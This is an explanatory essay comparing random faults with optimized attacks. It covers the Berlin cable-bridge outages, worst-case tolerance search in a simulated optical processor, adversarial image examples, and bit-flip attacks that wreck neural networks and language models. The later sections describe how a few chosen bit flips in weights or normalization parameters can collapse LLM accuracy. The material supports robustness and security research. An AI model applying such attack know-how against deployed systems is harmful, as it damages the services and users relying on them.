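# Random errors and optimized attacks: which does more damage, and where AI without goals falls between them

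## What it means for an error to be random and an action to be optimized

A random error is a disturbance whose occurrence does not depend on the harm it will do, as when a part wears out, a typist hits the wrong key, or stray radiation flips a bit in memory. An optimized action is a disturbance that some process selected from many possible ones because it scored well on some measure. A burglar who walks around a house and climbs in through the one unlocked window has carried out an optimized action, while a branch that falls on the same window in a storm is a random error. Engineers mostly treat errors as a reliability problem and attacks as a security problem. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because a capable AI system may do harm without aiming to, and it is not obvious whether such harm is more like a random error or an optimized action.

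Berlin's electricity grid has suffered both a random error and an optimized attack at the same kind of spot. On 19 February 2019 a civil engineering firm, drilling horizontally at the entrance to a bridge in the district of Köpenick, cut through two 110-kilovolt cable systems, one of them the backup for the other. According to Stromnetz Berlin's *Power failure in Köpenick* (2019), a notice from the company that runs the city's distribution grid, around 34,000 customers had no power for about 31 hours. The head of the company's crisis team said that nothing like it had happened in Berlin before.

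On 3 January 2026 a fire on another cable bridge, over the Teltow Canal in the south-west of the city, disabled five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage cables. About 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses initially lost power, according to the city government's *Stromausfall im Berliner Südwesten am 3. Januar 2026* (Senat von Berlin, 2026). This time the cause was arson. Stromnetz Berlin's *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026) describes a "targeted attack", and the company needed about 100 hours to reconnect everyone. The high-voltage cables met the n−1 rule, under which an area must stay supplied when any one component fails. But the rule does not require the spare cable to take a different route, and here the cables crossed the canal on one bridge.

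The accident and the attack did damage of a similar order. The drilling accident caused a loss of about a million customer-hours (34,000 customers times 31 hours). In the arson case, 27,200 households were still without power on the evening of the third day, about 61 hours after the outage began, which puts the loss at 1.6 million household-hours or more; if every household had waited the full 100 hours, it would have been 4.5 million. The accident and the attack differed in how likely they were to hit such a vulnerable spot. The Senat von Berlin reported in *Lehren aus dem Blackout vom 09.-11. September im Südosten Berlins* (2025) that the grid is about 35,000 kilometres long and that its high- and medium-voltage parts follow the n−1 rule throughout. Most accidents therefore hit a stretch where another part of the grid can take over. In June 2017 a single damaged cable cut off 67,700 households,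 twice the number of customers in 2019, but the operator switched most of them to another part of the grid within two and a half hours, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *67,000 households affected by power failure in Treptow-Köpenick for two hours* (2017). An arsonist who looks for the bridge does not have to hit it by chance. The crisis manager of 2019 knew of no precedent for his outage; arson later caused two large ones within four months, the first of them in September 2025, with 50,000 households cut off. Two attacks are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the accident record gave little indication of the risk of attack.

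### The terms

More exactly, a *random error* is a disturbance whose probability is not influenced by how much damage it would do. It can still have causes and be more likely in some places than in others. The drilling firm had its reasons for working at the bridge, and cables and construction sites are both common at bridges, so a drill was more likely to hit cables there than in a park. (Accidents that cluster in this way can do much more harm than independent ones.) The event was still a random error because no person or process steered the drill there for the sake of the damage.

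An *optimized action* is a disturbance that some process selects from many candidates because it scores highly on some measure, which may or may not be damage. The definition does not depend on motive. A contractor who compares a hundred routes for a trench and takes the cheapest has optimized, and if the cheapest ground happens to be where the cables run, choosing by price steers the trench toward the cables.

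A *weak point* is a component, an input or a combination of faults where a small disturbance causes a large loss. The *disturbance budget* is the limit on how much may change, such as the number of bits flipped or cables cut. A comparison between random and optimized disturbances is fair only when both have the same budget, so the two Berlin outages are a poor comparison: the drill severed two cable systems, and the fire damaged fifteen cables.

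The *worst case* is the largest damage that any disturbance within the budget can do. Let D(x) be the damage from a disturbance x, and B the set of disturbances that the budget allows. A random error X in B does E[D(X)] damage on average, while a perfect search for damage achieves the maximum of D(x) over all x in B. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the perfect search always does at least as much damage as a random error does on average. Selection for some other measure can do damage near the maximum, like the contractor's trench, or well below the random average, as when a contractor picks routes for their distance from cables.

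A third category is the *goal-less system*, which produces outputs without choosing them for their effects on the world. The usual vocabulary doesn't fit such a system well when it is also highly capable. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for example, divides the field into unintentional failures and intentional adversarial actions. An AI model without goals intends nothing, so its harms would count as failures. Yet its outputs are hardly random, because training, and often a further step of picking the best of several answers, has selected them for something.

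### Murphy's computer and Satan's

The classic statement of the contrast comes from cryptography, in Ross Anderson and Roger Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). The paper is about protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines on a network establish who they are talking to. Researchers kept finding holes in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol may consist of only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham's explanation was that an opponent can alter the messages at will. Designing for a network controlled by such an opponent means programming what they call Satan's computer, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

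"Programming Satan's Computer" mentions Murphy's computer only in passing, as the more common problem that its lessons might also help with. The name comes from the proverb that whatever can go wrong will. Bruce Schneier explained the difference between the two computers in his 2001 foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*. Murphy's computer suffers random errors and mistakes, while on Satan's computer an intelligent adversary repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

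Suppose an opponent replaces an encrypted message with random bits. The receiver decrypts it into gibberish, and a little redundancy, such as a fixed pattern that all genuine messages carry, is enough to expose the swap. By contrast, in a protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in the early 1980s, one message contained a signed key but did not name the intended recipient, so a dishonest recipient could pass the signed part on to somebody else and pose as the sender. The new receiver's checks would find nothing wrong because the signature was genuine. No plausible amount of line noise would have produced that message. The flaw went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in one of Needham's own protocols lasted seventeen.

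Reliability engineering grew out of Murphy's side. Failures that happen by chance have rates, which engineers can measure and multiply. If a component fails with probability one in a thousand over some period, and its spare fails independently with the same probability, the chance of losing both is one in a million. The n−1 rule applies the same reasoning to cables. This reasoning works only if the failures are independent. If both cables cross the same bridge, losing the bridge means losing both, so the chance of losing both is at least the chance of losing the bridge.

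Optimized attacks have no stable rate to measure, because an attacker can respond to the defender's predictions, whereas an earthquake does not respond to a hazard map. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which a defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking, skips the top two because the defender may be ready for them, skips the bottom two because they would probably fail, and carries out the middle one. Whatever order the experts choose, the attacks they rank as most likely then have zero probability.

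Security engineers therefore tend to assume that someone will find a weakness, and ask how much damage would follow, rather than estimate how likely the discovery is. Redundancy also helps less against attackers, because an identical spare has the same flaw. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reliability and Security* (2004) relays the security researcher Crispin Cowan's point that redundancy can deal with random faults, but flaws that attackers induce need different protections. Secrecy, however, can help against attackers, though not against chance. The Berlin government declined to say how many other places in the grid bundle their cables as the burnt bridge did, saying the answer could be misused. Hiding cable locations could make accidental drill damage more likely, since a drilling firm ought to know where the cables are.

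### Three meanings of "less damaging"

The claim that random errors are less damaging than optimized actions could mean that the average error does less damage, that an error is less likely to cause damage above some stated level (the tail probability), or that all the errors over a period do less damage in total. One of these can easily be true while another is false, and people arguing about accidents and attacks often switch between them without noticing.

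Energy Chronicle's *Power outages increased by four percent, but were resolved more quickly* (2025) cites the federal regulator's figures for Germany in 2024, which show 164,645 interruptions of more than three minutes and an average of 11.67 minutes without power per customer. Assuming 50 million customers, the year's total was about 9.7 million customer-hours, or about 59 per interruption. The fire in the January 2026 attack caused at least 1.6 million customer-hours of outage, making it more than 25,000 times as damaging as an average interruption. But even using the highest estimate for the fire, a year of ordinary faults across the country did at least twice as much damage in total.

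Two machines can also rank differently on average damage and tail risk. Suppose one causes 10 units of damage every time it fails, while the other causes 50,000 units once in 10,000 failures and none the rest of the time. The second machine does less damage per failure on average, 5 units against 10, but only it can cause a disaster.

The Berlin government's own account contained something like this confusion. A member of the state parliament asked about the fact that a single attack at one point had defeated all the redundancy. The government replied that the grid was among the safest in Germany, with an average of only 8.7 minutes of lost supply per customer in 2024. The question was about a rare, extreme event, and an average says little about those. This average also excludes some of them, because Bundesnetzagentur (2025), the regulator that calculates the index, leaves out interruptions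 due to force majeure, such as extreme events. A grid can therefore score very well on this index and still depend on a bridge like that one.

### How many tries it takes

Whether chance ever finds a weak point depends on how many chances it gets. If a random error hits the weak point with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. N independent errors all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one hit is

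1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, a thousand errors have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing at least one hit. A million errors produce one hit on average, but the chance of at least one is about 63 percent, because 26 percent of runs that long have two or more hits and 37 percent have none. Three million errors raise the chance to 95 percent.

A searcher works on p and can leave N small.

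| Chance of a hit per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 1,000 tries | 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million (blind) | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in ten (informed) | 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A saboteur's advantage over random error comes mostly from information, and ill will adds little. Suppose one place in a million is weak. Choosing places at random, with repeats allowed, takes a million tries on average to find it. A saboteur who doesn't know where to look but never repeats a miss needs about 500,000. If each try also rules out half of the remaining places, 20 tries are enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A saboteur with a map that shows the weak place needs only one.

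Searching for the best action sometimes gains little over choosing at random. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can make only one attack and has two plans, A with a 30 percent chance of success and B with a 60 percent chance. Choosing between them by coin toss would succeed 45 percent of the time, and always choosing B would succeed 60 percent of the time. An attacker who can first find out whether B would work, and use A if it would not, succeeds 72 percent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). That is 1.6 times the success rate of the coin toss, whereas the corresponding factor for a single try in the table above is 100,000.

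With enough tries, random errors can also match an optimized attack. *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2016) quotes Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell, who argued in a mailing-list discussion that for systems with very low permitted failure rates, Murphy is indistinguishable from Satan, because nature could also produce the worst attack a human adversary could. He made an exception for coordinated attacks on independent components, which is consistent with the formula. An attacker who knows both components needs only two attacks, but if two separate one-in-a-million faults must coincide by chance, p falls to one in a trillion, and a million tries leave only a one-in-a-million chance that they will.

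In theory, the gap between random and optimized disturbances with the same budget can be a factor of 1.6 or of 100,000. Its size depends on how rare the weak points are, how much a searcher can learn about them and how often random disturbances occur. For real systems, somebody has to measure the gap, ideally by applying both kinds of disturbance to the same system and comparing the damage.

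## Random noise and worst-case changes within the same tolerance

Manufactured parts never match their drawings exactly, so designers give each specified value a tolerance, a range within which it may vary. Ordinary manufacturing gives every unit a random combination of deviations, while a person or an algorithm can search the same ranges for the most damaging combination. The full set of tolerances is the disturbance budget, and it is the same in both cases.

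### Adding up small deviations

Suppose a device has D settings, and let z_i be the deviation of setting i, scaled so that −1 and 1 are the two ends of its tolerance. In the simplest model each setting adds its own contribution to the damage:

damage = e0 + g_1·z_1 + g_2·z_2 + … + g_D·z_D

Here e0 is the damage when every setting is exactly right, and g_i is the sensitivity to setting i. If each z_i is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the contributions average to zero and the mean damage is e0. In the worst case, every setting is at the harmful end of its range, and the damage is e0 + |g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_D|. Random units rarely come close to the worst case, because helpful deviations in some settings offset harmful ones in others. The variance of the random damage is only (g_1² + g_2² + … + g_D²)/3.

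For 100 settings with a sensitivity of 1 each, the standard deviation is √(100/3), or about 5.8. The worst of 1,000 random units is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean, or about 19 above it, while the true worst case is 100 above it. Even the worst of a million units would be only about 28 above the mean, and fewer than one in 10^17 would reach 50.

Now suppose that only one setting matters and its sensitivity is 100. The worst case is still 100 above the mean, but a random unit comes close to it whenever that one setting falls near the worse end of its range. The worst of 1,000 random units averages 99.8 above the mean.

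| Settings that matter | Sensitivity of each | Worst of 1,000 random units (above the mean) | True worst case (above the mean) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 57 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 19 | 100 | 5.3 |

The gap is therefore wide when serious damage requires many settings to line up, and it vanishes when one setting decides everything.

An attacker can easily search this model by measuring the damage with every setting at its nominal value, then moving one setting at a time and noting whether the damage rises or falls. After 101 measurements, the attacker knows the harmful end of all 100 ranges and can combine them. Random sampling gets to 19 with ten times as many measurements because it doesn't use earlier results to choose later draws.

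With D equally sensitive settings, the worst case exceeds the mean by roughly √(3D / (2 ln N)) times as much as the worst of N random units does. This ratio grows with the square root of D but shrinks only with the square root of ln N, so going from a thousand units to a million reduces it by a factor of 1.4. The ratio is smaller if the sensitivities are unequal.

### A simulated optical processor

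Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, but only as intuition for a much messier system. They simulated a processor that does part of a neural network's calculation by passing light through a lens, a patterned mask and a second lens. The networks were neural operators, which learn to predict the solutions of physical equations, such as the pressure and flow in a heat exchanger. Each of the processor's four optical layers had eight settings with tolerances, including mask alignment, focus and crosstalk (how far neighbouring pixels blur into each other), for a total of 32 tolerances.

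Roy and colleagues trained 120 models (four tasks, six training methods and five repeats of each combination). For every model, they measured the error on 1,000 random devices within the tolerances, then used several methods to search for a bad device. Some of these methods follow the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, while others repeatedly modify the worst devices found so far.

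In all 120 models, the searched device had a larger error than any of the 1,000 random ones. Its error was 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst of the 1,000, and 1.08 to 3.10 times that of the worst of 200 (median 1.79). In one group of heat-exchanger models, someone who had tested 200 random devices would have concluded that the tolerances hardly mattered, because the error averaged 0.35 percent on a perfectly adjusted device and 0.44 percent on the worst of the 200. On the searched device, it averaged 1.18 percent.

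The search had an advantage because it used 16,256 evaluations per model, so the team gave random sampling the same number on 24 of the models. The error found by the search was still 1.21 to 2.26 times as large. For one model per task, the team tried 100,000 random devices, and the worst error among them was only 47 to 68 percent of the error found by the search. By contrast, on three of the four tasks, 30 steps of gradient search from near the middle of the ranges came within about 3 percent of the highest error found, at least for models trained on devices from across the tolerance range. Most of the advantage, then, came from knowing which changes increase the error. A gradient search of this kind isn't always possible, because it needs a simulator that can calculate the gradient.

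Random sampling did much better when it used only corners, which are devices with every setting at one end of its range or the other. In the additive model the worst case is always a corner, and in the example with 100 settings the worst of 1,000 random corners would reach about 32 instead of 19. In the simulation, random corners came within 10 percent of the error found by search in 8 of the 24 models. Sampling only corners uses some information about where damage is likely, so it is a small step from random error toward search.

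For four of the heat-exchanger models, however, the search found an error 1.52 to 1.90 times that of the worst corner. Many of the worst devices combined the sharpest crosstalk setting with an almost perfectly aligned mask, so they weren't corners, and an engineer who tested only the most blurred and misaligned devices would have missed them. The models may have adapted to the imperfections present in training, though Roy and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

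Besides its 32 settings, each simulated device has small random manufacturing errors in its individual pixels, which the main comparison kept fixed. When the team tested the searched settings with 20 fresh sets of pixel errors, their average error still matched or exceeded the worst of 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 models. In the other four it fell below, to as little as 0.67 times the random maximum. In those four models, the pixel errors mattered about as much as the settings, and the search had tuned the settings to one particular set of pixel errors. The test also put the search at a disadvantage by comparing its average with the random maximum. An optimized action can lose its advantage if the details it exploits change before it takes effect.

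The number of independent settings also mattered. When all four layers had to share the same eight settings, the error found by search was only 1.07 to 1.44 times that of the worst of 200 random devices, although sharing also changed which devices were possible. An early pilot instead treated 2.88 million individual pixel errors as settings. Twenty random draws left the model's error at about 2 percent, while a gradient search raised it to 48.9 percent. The pilot used an older simulator with known defects, and no manufacturing process would coordinate millions of pixel errors, but the result gives an idea of how large the gap between random and searched errors can become when a search can combine very many small changes.

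These results come from a simulation of a processor that nobody has built. The tolerances are plausible values rather than measurements of a real product, and real manufacturing doesn't spread deviations evenly across their ranges, so the exact ratios are a poor guide to any actual device. Within the simulation, the ratios probably understate the gap between random and worst-case deviations, because the search may have missed devices worse than the worst one it found.

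### What the worst of 59 samples can show

Nuclear engineers have a standard method for drawing conclusions from random samples, based on a result the statistician S. S. Wilks published in 1941. They run a computer model of a reactor 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and take the worst result. Each run has a 95 percent chance of falling outside the worst 5 percent of possible results, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent. The engineers can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the worst of the 59 runs is in the worst 5 percent. If that result is acceptable, they can be fairly sure that at least 95 percent of all possible results are.

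The rule needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the number of inputs, but it puts no limit on how bad the remaining 5 percent can be. In the example with 100 equally sensitive settings, the 95th percentile is 9.5 above the mean, and the worst of 59 units would typically be about 13 above it. The rule would have worked, since 13 exceeds the 95th percentile, but the true worst case is 100.

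Roy and colleagues applied the rule to their heat-exchanger models, using the error in the average pressure and an illustrative limit of 1 percent. In eleven of the models that passed, a targeted search found a device within the tolerances that exceeded the limit, with errors from 1.01 to 1.76 percent. The worst-of-59 errors of these models were only 0.29 to 0.59 percent, and none of their 1,000 random devices had exceeded the limit. Random testing is the right tool for a manufacturer who can accept a few bad units in a thousand and needs to know how often they occur, but it can't support a guarantee that every unit within the tolerances will work.

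Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random tests can hardly distinguish a machine learning system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails, but a search for failures can. And if a capable adversary tries hard to make a system fail and cannot, that is good evidence that random errors won't either. But it is hard to know whether the adversary tried hard enough. Estimating average performance may take only a few hundred samples, while calculating the worst case is usually infeasible, and Carlini and colleagues report that other researchers quickly broke most published defences against such attacks.

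### Noise and attacks on images

Those defences were mostly for image classifiers. For over a decade, researchers have studied how differently random and chosen disturbances affect these classifiers. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, 3,072 for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The same classifiers usually still label images correctly when much larger amounts of random noise are added.

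Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much larger random noise must be than the smallest successful attack to change a classifier's label. An image can be treated as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each number in the image. A decision boundary near the point separates it from images that the classifier labels differently. The smallest successful attack goes straight to the boundary. Only about 1/√d of the length of a random change points toward the boundary, so if the boundary is nearly flat, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest attack to reach it. This is the additive model again, with pixels in place of settings. For the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of test images, √d is about 400.

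Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The factor then becomes √(d/m). With 1 percent of the directions, the attacker needs a change 10 times as large as the smallest attack, while random noise on an ImageNet photograph needs one about 400 times as large. In tests on four networks, with as few as 1 percent of the directions available, the average change required was within 10 percent of the prediction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of random noise, such as noise that affects only a few pixels.

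Conversely, a classifier's error rate under random noise can be used to estimate how close the nearest adversarial example is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a classifier with a flat boundary that mislabels 1 percent of noisy copies of an image, where the noise added to each number in the image has a standard deviation of 0.1. The boundary must then be 0.23 away from the image (0.1 times 2.33, the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 1 percent of a normal distribution). In a 3,072-dimensional image, the noise adds up to a typical change of 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. With only three dimensions, the typical change would be 0.17, so an attacker would need a larger change than typical noise makes to reach the boundary.

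Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but for most of the images that Ford and colleagues tested, the nearest error they could find was roughly as far away as it would be with a flat boundary. On this account, adversarial examples belong to the same region of errors that random noise occasionally reaches, and the attacker finds the nearest point in it, so they aren't a special kind of failure. Several published defences that had turned out not to stop attacks didn't reduce errors in noise either, so a quick test with random noise could have shown that they were ineffective.

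That favours random testing, but only if the shape of the boundary is known. Roy and colleagues tried something comparable by fitting a curve to the largest errors among their 100,000 random devices and extrapolating. For two of the four tasks, the extrapolated maximum error was smaller than one the search had already found.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured the gap more directly. They found a small successful attack on each image, then tried 2,000 random changes up to several times as large. In three collections of small images, random changes up to five times the size of the attack fooled the classifier on about 3 to 13 percent of the test images that were open to attack, even though one success in 2,000 tries was enough for an image to count. At up to ten times the size, the figure rose to between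 36 and 57 percent. For the much larger ImageNet photographs, it was 1.4 to 2.5 percent at up to ten times the size, as one would expect if the gap grows with dimension.

Random changes nevertheless fooled the classifier on small images more often than a flat boundary would allow. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and ε away from the image, a random change of size up to δ crosses it with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where n is the number of dimensions. For a 3,072-dimensional image and changes up to ten times the attack's size, that limit is about one in ten million per try. This is far too low for 2,000 tries to fool the classifier on 41 percent of images, as they did in one of the collections. Either the boundaries curve toward the images, or the attacks were not the smallest possible. The second explanation could be enough by itself, because if the boundary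 were only half as far away as the attack's size suggests, the limit would rise to about 1 percent per try.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the gap disappears. If typical images lie closer to the boundary as the number of dimensions grows, random noise keeps a fixed chance of pushing them across it. Such a classifier would be useless in practice, since almost any disturbance could change its answer. A wide gap therefore requires a classifier that is reasonably robust to random noise.

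It is less clear whether training on random noise protects a network against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it helped moderately, whereas Sutton and colleagues found no significant benefit and a large loss of accuracy. Training on searched disturbances seems to work better. In the optical simulation, models that received extra training on a mixture of random and searched devices had the lowest searched error on every task, on average 13 to 44 percent below that of models whose extra training used only random devices. The mixed training also took more computation. Even after the mixed training, a search could find devices with 1.08 to 2.44 times the error of the worst of 200 random ones.

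These image experiments used old and mostly small networks, so their figures shouldn't be read as estimates for the models of 2026. Recent work on neural operators suggests that the basic problem remains. Roy and colleagues cite another 2026 paper from their group, in which changes to a few inputs raised the error of such networks from about 1.5 percent to between 37 and 63 percent. Researchers also can't yet prove that no such disturbance exists within realistic tolerances. The team calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the error of two of their optical models. The limit was within 9 percent of the highest error found when the tolerances were at most 0.5 percent of their full width, but at full width it was at least 600 million times the highest error found.

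## Random and chosen bit flips in neural networks

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer stores each weight as a row of bits. Radiation or a worn chip can flip one of those bits from 0 to 1 or back. An attacker can sometimes flip bits in a neighbouring program's memory by exploiting electrical interference between memory cells. In both cases the size of the disturbance is the number of flipped bits, so random and chosen flips in the same network are fairly easy to compare.

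### Why some bits matter more than others

Many networks store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, which the computer multiplies by a scale factor. The lowest bit counts for 1, the next for 2, and so on up to 64, while the top bit counts for −128. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1, so the scale factor is 1/127. A weight of 0.50 becomes 0.51 if its lowest bit flips and −0.50 if its top bit flips. Flipping the top bit changes the weight 128 times as much as flipping the lowest, but no flip can push the weight much beyond the layer's normal range.

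Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. A flip in the exponent can multiply a weight by a very large factor. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.5 in a 16-bit format. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight to 0.500488, while flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to 32,768.

The weight's position in the network matters too, because an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones and can grow. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 20 chosen bits in the first layer of an image classifier with ten possible labels, and its accuracy fell to 10 percent, no better than guessing. When they chose 20 bits in the last layer instead, the classifier still labelled 84.6 percent of images correctly.

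### Thirteen chosen flips and a hundred random ones

In the same paper's main experiment, Rakin and colleagues were the first to search for the most damaging bits in a network with 8-bit weights. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier that labels 69.8 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly and whose weights take up 93.5 million bits. They chose which bits to flip using the network's gradients, and needed 13 flips (the median of five attempts) to bring the accuracy down to about 0.1 percent, the same as guessing among 1,000 labels. A hundred random flips lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point, around a hundredth of the drop caused by the 13 chosen flips.

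Larger networks were no harder to disable. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits as ResNet-18, but 11 chosen flips were enough to disable it. There are nearly 10^94 ways to pick 13 bits out of 93.5 million, and although many other combinations would presumably work, a hundred random flips evidently don't usually include one. Training the network on flips found by search didn't protect it, although similar training did help in the optical simulation. Rakin and colleagues suggest that some vulnerable bits always remain because there are so many to choose from.

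With floating-point weights, by contrast, flipping the top exponent bit of a single randomly chosen weight could disable ResNet-18 completely. If the bit is also chosen at random, a flip in a 32-bit format hits a top exponent bit one time in 32. If every such hit is fatal, a hundred random flips have a 96 percent chance of disabling the network, whereas the same number in the 8-bit version has a barely noticeable effect.

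The number format therefore determines whether random flips are enough to cause serious damage. In the floating-point network, every weight contains a bit that can ruin the calculation, so an attacker gains little by searching for one, as in the additive model with one decisive setting. The 8-bit format limits the damage from any one flip, so seriously damaging ResNet-18 took a combination of flips that is very unlikely to occur at random.

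### Single flips in language models

A single chosen bit flip can ruin a language model's accuracy, even though language models have many more weights than image classifiers. Guo and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, and on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. In the 16-bit floating-point versions, one chosen flip reduced every model's accuracy to zero on both tests. In compressed versions, where the search could change only the 8-bit weights, one flip brought accuracy below chance in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test.

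Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept the weight within the normal range of its layer, so these results don't come from absurdly large weights. They report the best of three runs, so a typical run may have done less damage. They also measured accuracy on only 100 examples per test, but a fall from around 70 percent to zero is far too large to be sampling error.

The harmful bits clustered in a few places. In one Llama model, many were in a single component of an early layer, though the search found 18 more elsewhere when the team excluded that component. Harmful bits are still very rare. The 16-bit version of Qwen3-14B has about 237 billion bits, and the search found 40 that could each lower the model's MMLU score below chance if flipped, or about one in six billion. The true share must be higher, because the search tested only its 100 best candidates and skipped flips that would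 produce enormous values.

But a bit that scores highly in a search may do little damage. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five published methods, each of which picked 64 bits in each of three language models, and flipped the bits one at a time. Of the 960 flips, 747 reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU by less than a tenth, and only 125 reduced it by half or more. One method picked 62 bits that at least halved the accuracy of Mistral-7B, but none of its 64 bits in Gemma-2-2B reduced accuracy by even a tenth. Researchers originally designed these methods to find groups of bits that do damage together, so the scores can be a poor guide to what one flip will do. In the terms used here, all 960 flips were optimized actions, but for most of them the measure used to choose the bits did not match actual damage closely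 enough.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, compared flipping bits chosen by a search with flipping random bits. Average accuracy was 5.2 percent after flipping the most damaging group of chosen bits and 57.3 percent after flipping random ones. The other studies also found that chosen flips do more damage, but the size of the difference here is hard to interpret because the paper is unclear about how many bits were flipped in each test. The paper also makes sensational claims about models turning malicious.

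### When random flips are enough

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested how well language models withstand random flips alone. They counted a trial as a collapse if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights, has a perplexity of about 25 when undamaged. In 500 trials, its perplexity usually stayed close to that level, but the model collapsed in 26 trials (5.2 percent), and in the worst its perplexity reached 6,442.

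Liu and Chen then examined representative collapses and found single flips that could ruin the model. All of these flips were in weights that multiply the same channel, one of the 768 numbers the layer receives as input. Values in this channel reach about 6, while those in neighbouring channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The error from a wrong weight is proportional to the number it multiplies, so the same flip disturbs the layer's output about 30 times as much in this channel as in an ordinary one.

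In the random trials, each bit flipped with a probability of 3 in 10,000. The model's storage size implies about 85 million 8-bit weights, or 680 million bits, so an average trial contained about 204,000 flips. When Liu and Chen used a guided search instead, 2 to 18 flips were enough to push each of eight models, including OPT-125M, over the same threshold.

We can still compare equal numbers of random and chosen flips if we assume that each collapse came from a single fatal bit. A collapse rate of 5.2 percent then means that about 180 of the 680 million bits are fatal, or one in 3.8 million. Eighteen random flips would ruin OPT-125M about once in 210,000 trials. An even chance of collapse would take about 2.6 million random flips, while someone who knows which bit is fatal would need only one.

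The same calculation for four larger models, each with 1,000 trials at the same error rate, gives very different results.

| Model | Random flips per trial | Trials that collapsed | Implied chance of collapse per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 204,000 | 26 of 500 | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 1 in 430 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 1 in 2.3 billion |
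| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 1 in 16 billion |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 1 in 450 million |

The estimates based on one or two collapses are very rough. But the two largest models are almost the same size, and one collapsed 34 times as often as the other, so the number of weights clearly isn't what protects a model from random flips.

Random trials also revealed a damaging single flip that the guided search had missed. The search needed at least two flips on every model, but one flip in the extreme channel raises OPT-125M's perplexity from 25 to about 2,500. The search did not find the worst case because it chose its flips step by step, using gradients that only estimate each flip's effect. The 500 random trials made 204,000 flips each, or about 100 million in total, which gave them many chances to hit a more damaging one.

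The same defence can work against random and chosen flips if both do their damage at the same weak points. Liu and Chen's defence mixes the channels mathematically before the computer stores the weights, so that no single channel carries such extreme values. Apart from rounding, the network calculates the same result as before. In their tests, none of the 1,000 random trials on each of the four larger models caused a collapse. Chosen flips also became less effective. The search took 79 flips to break OPT-125M, and six of the eight models were still below the threshold after 100.

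RADAR, another defence in the same comparison, was designed to catch chosen flips, but it made the damage from random ones far worse. It checks groups of 512 weights and suppresses any group that appears corrupted, which works reasonably well when an attacker has damaged only a few groups. In the random trials, about 70 percent of all groups contained at least one flip, and every trial on all four models ended in collapse, compared with at most 3.4 percent without a defence. Liu and Chen note that RADAR was not built for such dense errors. Still, the result shows that a system protected against chosen flips will not necessarily survive a large number of random ones.

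### Knowing roughly where to aim

The searches described so far required the exact values of the weights. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) studied how much damage an attacker could do without knowing those values. Networks with 8-bit weights usually keep a few small components in a more precise format, often 32 bits per number. In language models, these include the normalization weights, which keep signals at a suitable size as they pass between layers. The precise components make up less than 0.04 percent of the stored bits in the four language models the team tested, but flips there tend to do much more damage than flips in the 8-bit weights.

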